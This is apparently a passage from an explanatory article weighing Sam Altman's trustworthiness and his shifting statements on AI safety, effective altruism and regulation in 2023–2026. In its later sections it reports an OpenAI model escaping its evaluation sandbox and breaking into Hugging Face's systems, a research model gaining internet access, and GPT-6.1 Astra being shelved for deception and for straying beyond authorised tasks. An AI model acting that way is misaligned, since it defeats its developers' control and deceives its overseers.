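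roon is on the team, so he is in a good position to know this, but he gave no figures and was defending his employer. He was also describing 2026, and OpenAI could have badly underfunded one alignment team in 2023 and funded another generously since.

Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work and thinks it is worth doing. But he objects that this work mostly improves present-day systems, and he does not believe such methods will be enough for AI that is much smarter than people. He would have said the same of the superalignment team's research, so this objection is about OpenAI's scientific approach and has little to do with Altman's honesty.

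Adrien Ecoffet, another OpenAI researcher, defended policy proposals that the company published in April 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had complained that OpenAI acknowledged a possible loss of control over AI but offered little beyond trying to contain it. Others dismissed the proposals as public relations. Ecoffet said he had led a group of researchers who suggested many of the ideas, which is some evidence against that view. But he called scepticism "totally reasonable" and conceded that "at this stage these are just words".

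Christiano's return as a director of the OpenAI Foundation may matter more, since he evidently thought the company worth overseeing from the inside. But either trust in Altman or distrust of him could lead someone to take that job.

### Is there a pattern?

Mowshowitz thinks Altman "very obviously" cannot be trusted. But he also thinks Farrow and Marantz sometimes framed things to look suspicious, and he finds Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's. He suspects that Altman kept talking about the dangers of AI for longer than was good for business, though he says this may have helped to keep employees.

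An unnamed OpenAI board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman combined a strong wish to be liked with an almost "sociopathic" lack of concern about the consequences of deceiving people, and called the combination very rare. Mowshowitz thinks the combination is fairly common. He thinks Altman tells people whatever will keep them happy and useful, without much caring whether it is true or whether people later compare what he told them. He sees this as an extreme form of an ordinary social habit.

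Farrow was milder still, telling WNYC Studios that he did not find Altman especially Machiavellian and that Altman had begun to reckon sincerely with the downsides of being a people-pleaser. But he also said that most of the more than 100 people he and Marantz interviewed felt they could not rely on what Altman told them. Some of these critics feared that AI would kill everyone, while others didn't share that fear but thought nobody could run a large company this way.

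A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued instead that each limit Altman accepts on his power holds only "until the moment it would actually bind". The compute pledge fits this argument best, and the merge-and-assist clause fits less well because no rival has tested it.

A private pact that Altman made when he became chief executive also counts against the argument. He promised to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three confirm the pact, and Brockman called it "purely altruistic". In 2023 Sutskever wanted Altman out but Brockman did not, so Altman never had to honour it. The nonprofit board did use its power over him, though the result lasted only five days. A more mundane explanation for the broken promises is that OpenAI made them when they were easy to keep and abandoned them when chips and investors' money became scarce. If so, outsiders would still have little reason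 to rely on its next promise.

Altman has sometimes sought out his critics. Before he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he sent a draft to a safety researcher who disagreed with much of it. The researcher found that Altman had softened some of the wording to allow for other views, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind.

### Altman's response in April 2026

Altman told Farrow and Marantz in interviews that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The reporters also asked whether running an AI company required unusual integrity. He used to say yes without qualification, but this time he answered that many businesses could have a huge effect on society. He later sent a statement that the job "demands a heightened level of integrity".

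The investigation came out on 6 April 2026. Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. That afternoon he published a blog post with a photograph of his family, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

In the post, quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, Altman called the article "incendiary". He wrote that he had at first brushed aside a suggestion that it made things more dangerous for him, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Police had arrested a 20-year-old man, but PC Gamer noted at the time that they had not given a motive.

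Altman also apologised for some things. He called himself "a flawed person" and said he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". The Decoder quotes him saying his aversion to conflict had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". These admissions are close to Farrow's view of him, but they concern his temperament and leave open whether he told Amodei that a clause in the Microsoft contract did not exist.

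The technology newsletter Platformer, in *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, agreed that words have power and that nothing Altman had said about AI meant he deserved to be attacked. But it found his call for calm hollow because he had spent ten years warning about AI and his company was now trying to stifle regulation.

Altman wrote that AGI had a "ring of power" quality that drove people to do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". He returned to the subject on 26 April in OpenAI's statement *Our principles*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* observed that the statement's focus had moved away from that of the 2018 charter, with much more about the economic benefits of AI.

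If Altman did share control, his trustworthiness would matter less. But sharing control does not help if the danger is an AI that nobody can control. Yudkowsky accused OpenAI's founders of overlooking this problem in 2015.

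## What has Altman said about effective altruism and AI safety advocates?

In November 2022, a year before OpenAI's board fired Altman, effective altruism lost its most famous donor when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Sam Bankman-Fried had founded, went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn as much as he could and give it away. His fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier that year, almost entirely disappeared, according to Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

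People close to the movement disagreed about how much of this was its fault. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Statement on recent events* (2022) said that effective altruism "requires integrity" and that any executives who had defrauded customers had not acted on its principles. Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, blamed Bankman-Fried's effective altruist mindset.

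Altman's best-known comment on effective altruism was also about the movement as a whole. *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article by McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), quoted him calling it "incredibly flawed" and saying it showed "very weird emergent behavior". AI researchers use "emergent" for behaviour that arises when many parts interact, without anyone having designed it. So Altman seems to have been objecting to how effective altruists act as a group. In this comment, he did not accuse individual members of bad faith or deny that AI is dangerous.

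The Journal published the article on 22 November 2023, the day Altman's return was settled. The comment has no firm date, and reporters often print older remarks, so it is unsafe to treat it as a cause or a result of the firing, even though the timing makes it look like a reply to the directors who had fired him.

His other remarks from before the firing were friendlier, though they were about a person or the danger of AI itself. In February 2023, three months after FTX failed, he credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI.

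### What he has said about the danger

In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, published the statement. Amodei signed too, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

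Speaking to Congress that month, Altman also proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could take the licences away, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a later interview. But he had not signed the March 2023 open letter, backed by many safety advocates, that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

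After the firing, Altman presented himself as on the side of safety but was more critical of the people who worked on it. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said he had at times thought the board crisis would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". He also called scenarios such as an AI breaking out of its confinement "theatrical" risks. He thought a group of smart, well-meaning safety researchers had become stuck on this problem. He was glad that they worked on it, but felt that it had crowded other serious risks out of the discussion.

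Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, differed sharply in tone from the 2023 statement on extinction risk that he had signed. He wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and that so far it was less strange than one might expect. Most of the essay was about abundance, and it did not mention extinction. He still put solving alignment first in his plan, and only then focusing on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Nothing in the essay contradicts the statement, but someone who had read only the essay would not guess that Altman had signed it.

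A month later he sounded gloomier in a conversation with the comedian Theo Von. He agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI while offering a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

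In July 2026, the scenario he had called theatrical happened on a small scale. During an evaluation, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and came back with an answer. Altman described this as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 2 September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that any intellectually honest person would "feel the weight of responsibility".

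### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety bill. In August a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home. Calvin made this public in October, after the bill became law. He said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

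Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Encode denied that Musk paid for its work. Kwon's reason would justify questions about money and Musk, but it is a weaker reason to ask what Calvin had told legislators about a bill that would regulate OpenAI. It also does not explain very well why OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had helped compile a critical report called the OpenAI Files but had not joined Musk's lawsuit.

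Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI issued them, and nothing on record shows whether Altman chose their targets. But they show that OpenAI under Altman was willing to treat some safety advocates as possible agents of a competitor.

### Liberty and safety

Altman gave his fullest criticism of safety advocates' policies on 23 August 2026, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said he feared that AI might escape human control, but also that a few companies or people would end up controlling it. He thought fear of the first outcome could bring about the second. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people were "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they felt a need to protect the world and would "trade off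 a lot of liberty for safety".

SiliconANGLE and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* both took this as a veiled attack on Amodei. That is plausible, since Amodei is the best-known advocate of stronger safeguards, but Altman did not name him in the quoted remarks. TechRadar also attributed to Altman the view that governments should not regulate AI at all. This is hard to believe, because that same month OpenAI backed a California law that makes AI companies publish a safety framework and report any loss of control over a model. OpenAI also asked the state to add monitoring of models during development, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

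In October Politico asked Altman how his views differed from Anthropic's. "I think there's a lot of daylight," he replied. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026), he contrasted OpenAI with "some of the stricter AI safety people" and said the company believed "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He acknowledged that such harms were a downside of the "lighter touch" regulation he wanted.

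Altman was willing to accept some harm from AI, such as hacks, scams and misuse. Preventing all of it would mean severely restricting access to AI, and he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good with it than harm. But he would not accept catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control. His rule was to "accept bounded risks", meaning risks that people understand.

The rule is reasonable, and many safety advocates would agree that a scam and an extinction should not be weighed on the same scale. But it is harder to apply when a small incident may be a sign of a large danger. The Hugging Face break-in was a bounded harm judged by its effects, but it involved a model acting outside its developers' control, which is the sort of thing Altman said the world should not accept. Gary Marcus, an AI critic and professor emeritus at New York University, objected on different grounds,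 paraphrasing Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". He was pointing out that the people who would bear the harm are mostly not the people who would make the money, and Altman's comparison of total good with total harm does not account for this.

Altman also told Politico that some people thought AI was so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share the gains. He said he understood this view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*. In Huxiu's digest, the laboratory is in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters.

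Amodei has actually proposed a government regulator, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to require tests and audits and to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Several companies could still sell AI. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Altman that the company's proposed rules covered only frontier models, the most advanced ones. The two companies are closer on this point than Altman suggested, since he also wants limits and tests for frontier models and told Politico that he opposed licensing models a generation or two behind them.

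His complaint is stronger when applied to who can use and modify AI. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to endorse open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it has never released one. OpenAI released two in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed, so its customers also depend on a laboratory in San Francisco.

### The September slowdown

Altman was most sympathetic to safety advocates' policies in September 2026, between the Senra and Politico interviews. After an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", Fortune's editor-in-chief interviewed Altman about it on Friday 11 September. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) writes that he told her no gamble with humanity was acceptable, and that he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop development.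 He said OpenAI's planned IPO would be "ill-timed" amid such worries and would not happen before 2027.

He also alluded to a pact with other AI companies to slow down until safety and alignment work could catch up with models' capabilities. The next day Amodei publicly called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and said Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Altman supported the call the same day and promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. He had already mentioned a pact on the Friday, so he was probably not just reacting to Amodei's announcement.

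This was a change from 2023, when Altman did not sign the pause letter. But Amodei asked only for slower progress, while the letter called for a complete stop to the largest training runs. Altman also had new evidence, because an OpenAI model had since broken into another company.

At the end of the month, Brockman joined other AI executives at the White House to sign an agreement on voluntary industry standards, which was separate from the slowdown pact. President Trump had already rejected an international slowdown, despite warnings from Altman and Amodei.

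Trump's officials were meanwhile attacking effective altruism. The Department of War tweeted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could turn into legislation.

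Altman had once called effective altruism incredibly flawed, but in the published accounts of his September and October interviews he neither joins the administration's attacks on it nor defends it. That may only be because the interviewers didn't ask. He disagreed with the administration on the policy question behind the attacks, because he wanted the industry to slow down and thought the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules. He could hold those positions and still dislike effective altruism, although the officials' slogans implied otherwise.

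### Pauses and a shelved model

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people could monitor and control the model and that it would do what they intended.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, nine days after the Fortune interview, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The halt lasted until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now runs frontier training without live internet access, requires safety cases, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

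In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the safety chief Saachi Jain as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

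These decisions are better evidence of Altman's priorities than any interview, because OpenAI lost time and sales in a close race by making them. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence. A company has little choice but to stop and repair its defences after an escape, but OpenAI could have released this model with a warning, and the public might never have learned the test results. Still, the pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Altman has not yet faced the situation he described to Fortune, in which choosing safety would mean a loss large enough to make his investors revolt.

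On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, an interviewer at the New York Times' DealBook Summit asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He said he did not know, and that "they also don't really know what we're doing". *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes him as adding that racing "in the fog of war" was bad and that the times called for "more caution, not less caution".

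### Did he change with his audience?

Critics can find many contrasts in these remarks. Altman proposed a licensing agency to Congress when it was worried about AI, and three years later he was advocating a lighter touch. A month after publishing a cheerful essay, he agreed with an anxious comedian. In two September 2026 interviews with the same Axios reporter, four days apart, he first called the next models sobering and then said this was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* says of the two statements, "Neither claim is false, and OpenAI needs both of them believed."

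That is a fair description of how he chooses what to emphasise, and it fits the complaint from former colleagues that he tells people what they want to hear. But it doesn't show that his beliefs changed. He has said since 2015 that AI could end humanity, and OpenAI has argued since its launch that spreading the technology widely protects people. His warnings to Senra and Politico about a few people controlling AI continue OpenAI's argument.

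Altman has agreed with safety advocates about the danger and has sometimes supported their remedies too. He took Open Philanthropy's money and gave its leader a board seat. He later proposed licensing, then endorsed a slowdown. His reversal on licensing is smaller than it looks, because his 2023 proposal covered only the most powerful models and his 2026 objection was to licensing weaker ones. But he told Politico he wanted limits and testing for the most powerful models, and neither necessarily gives a regulator the power he proposed to Congress in 2023, to take away a company's licence.
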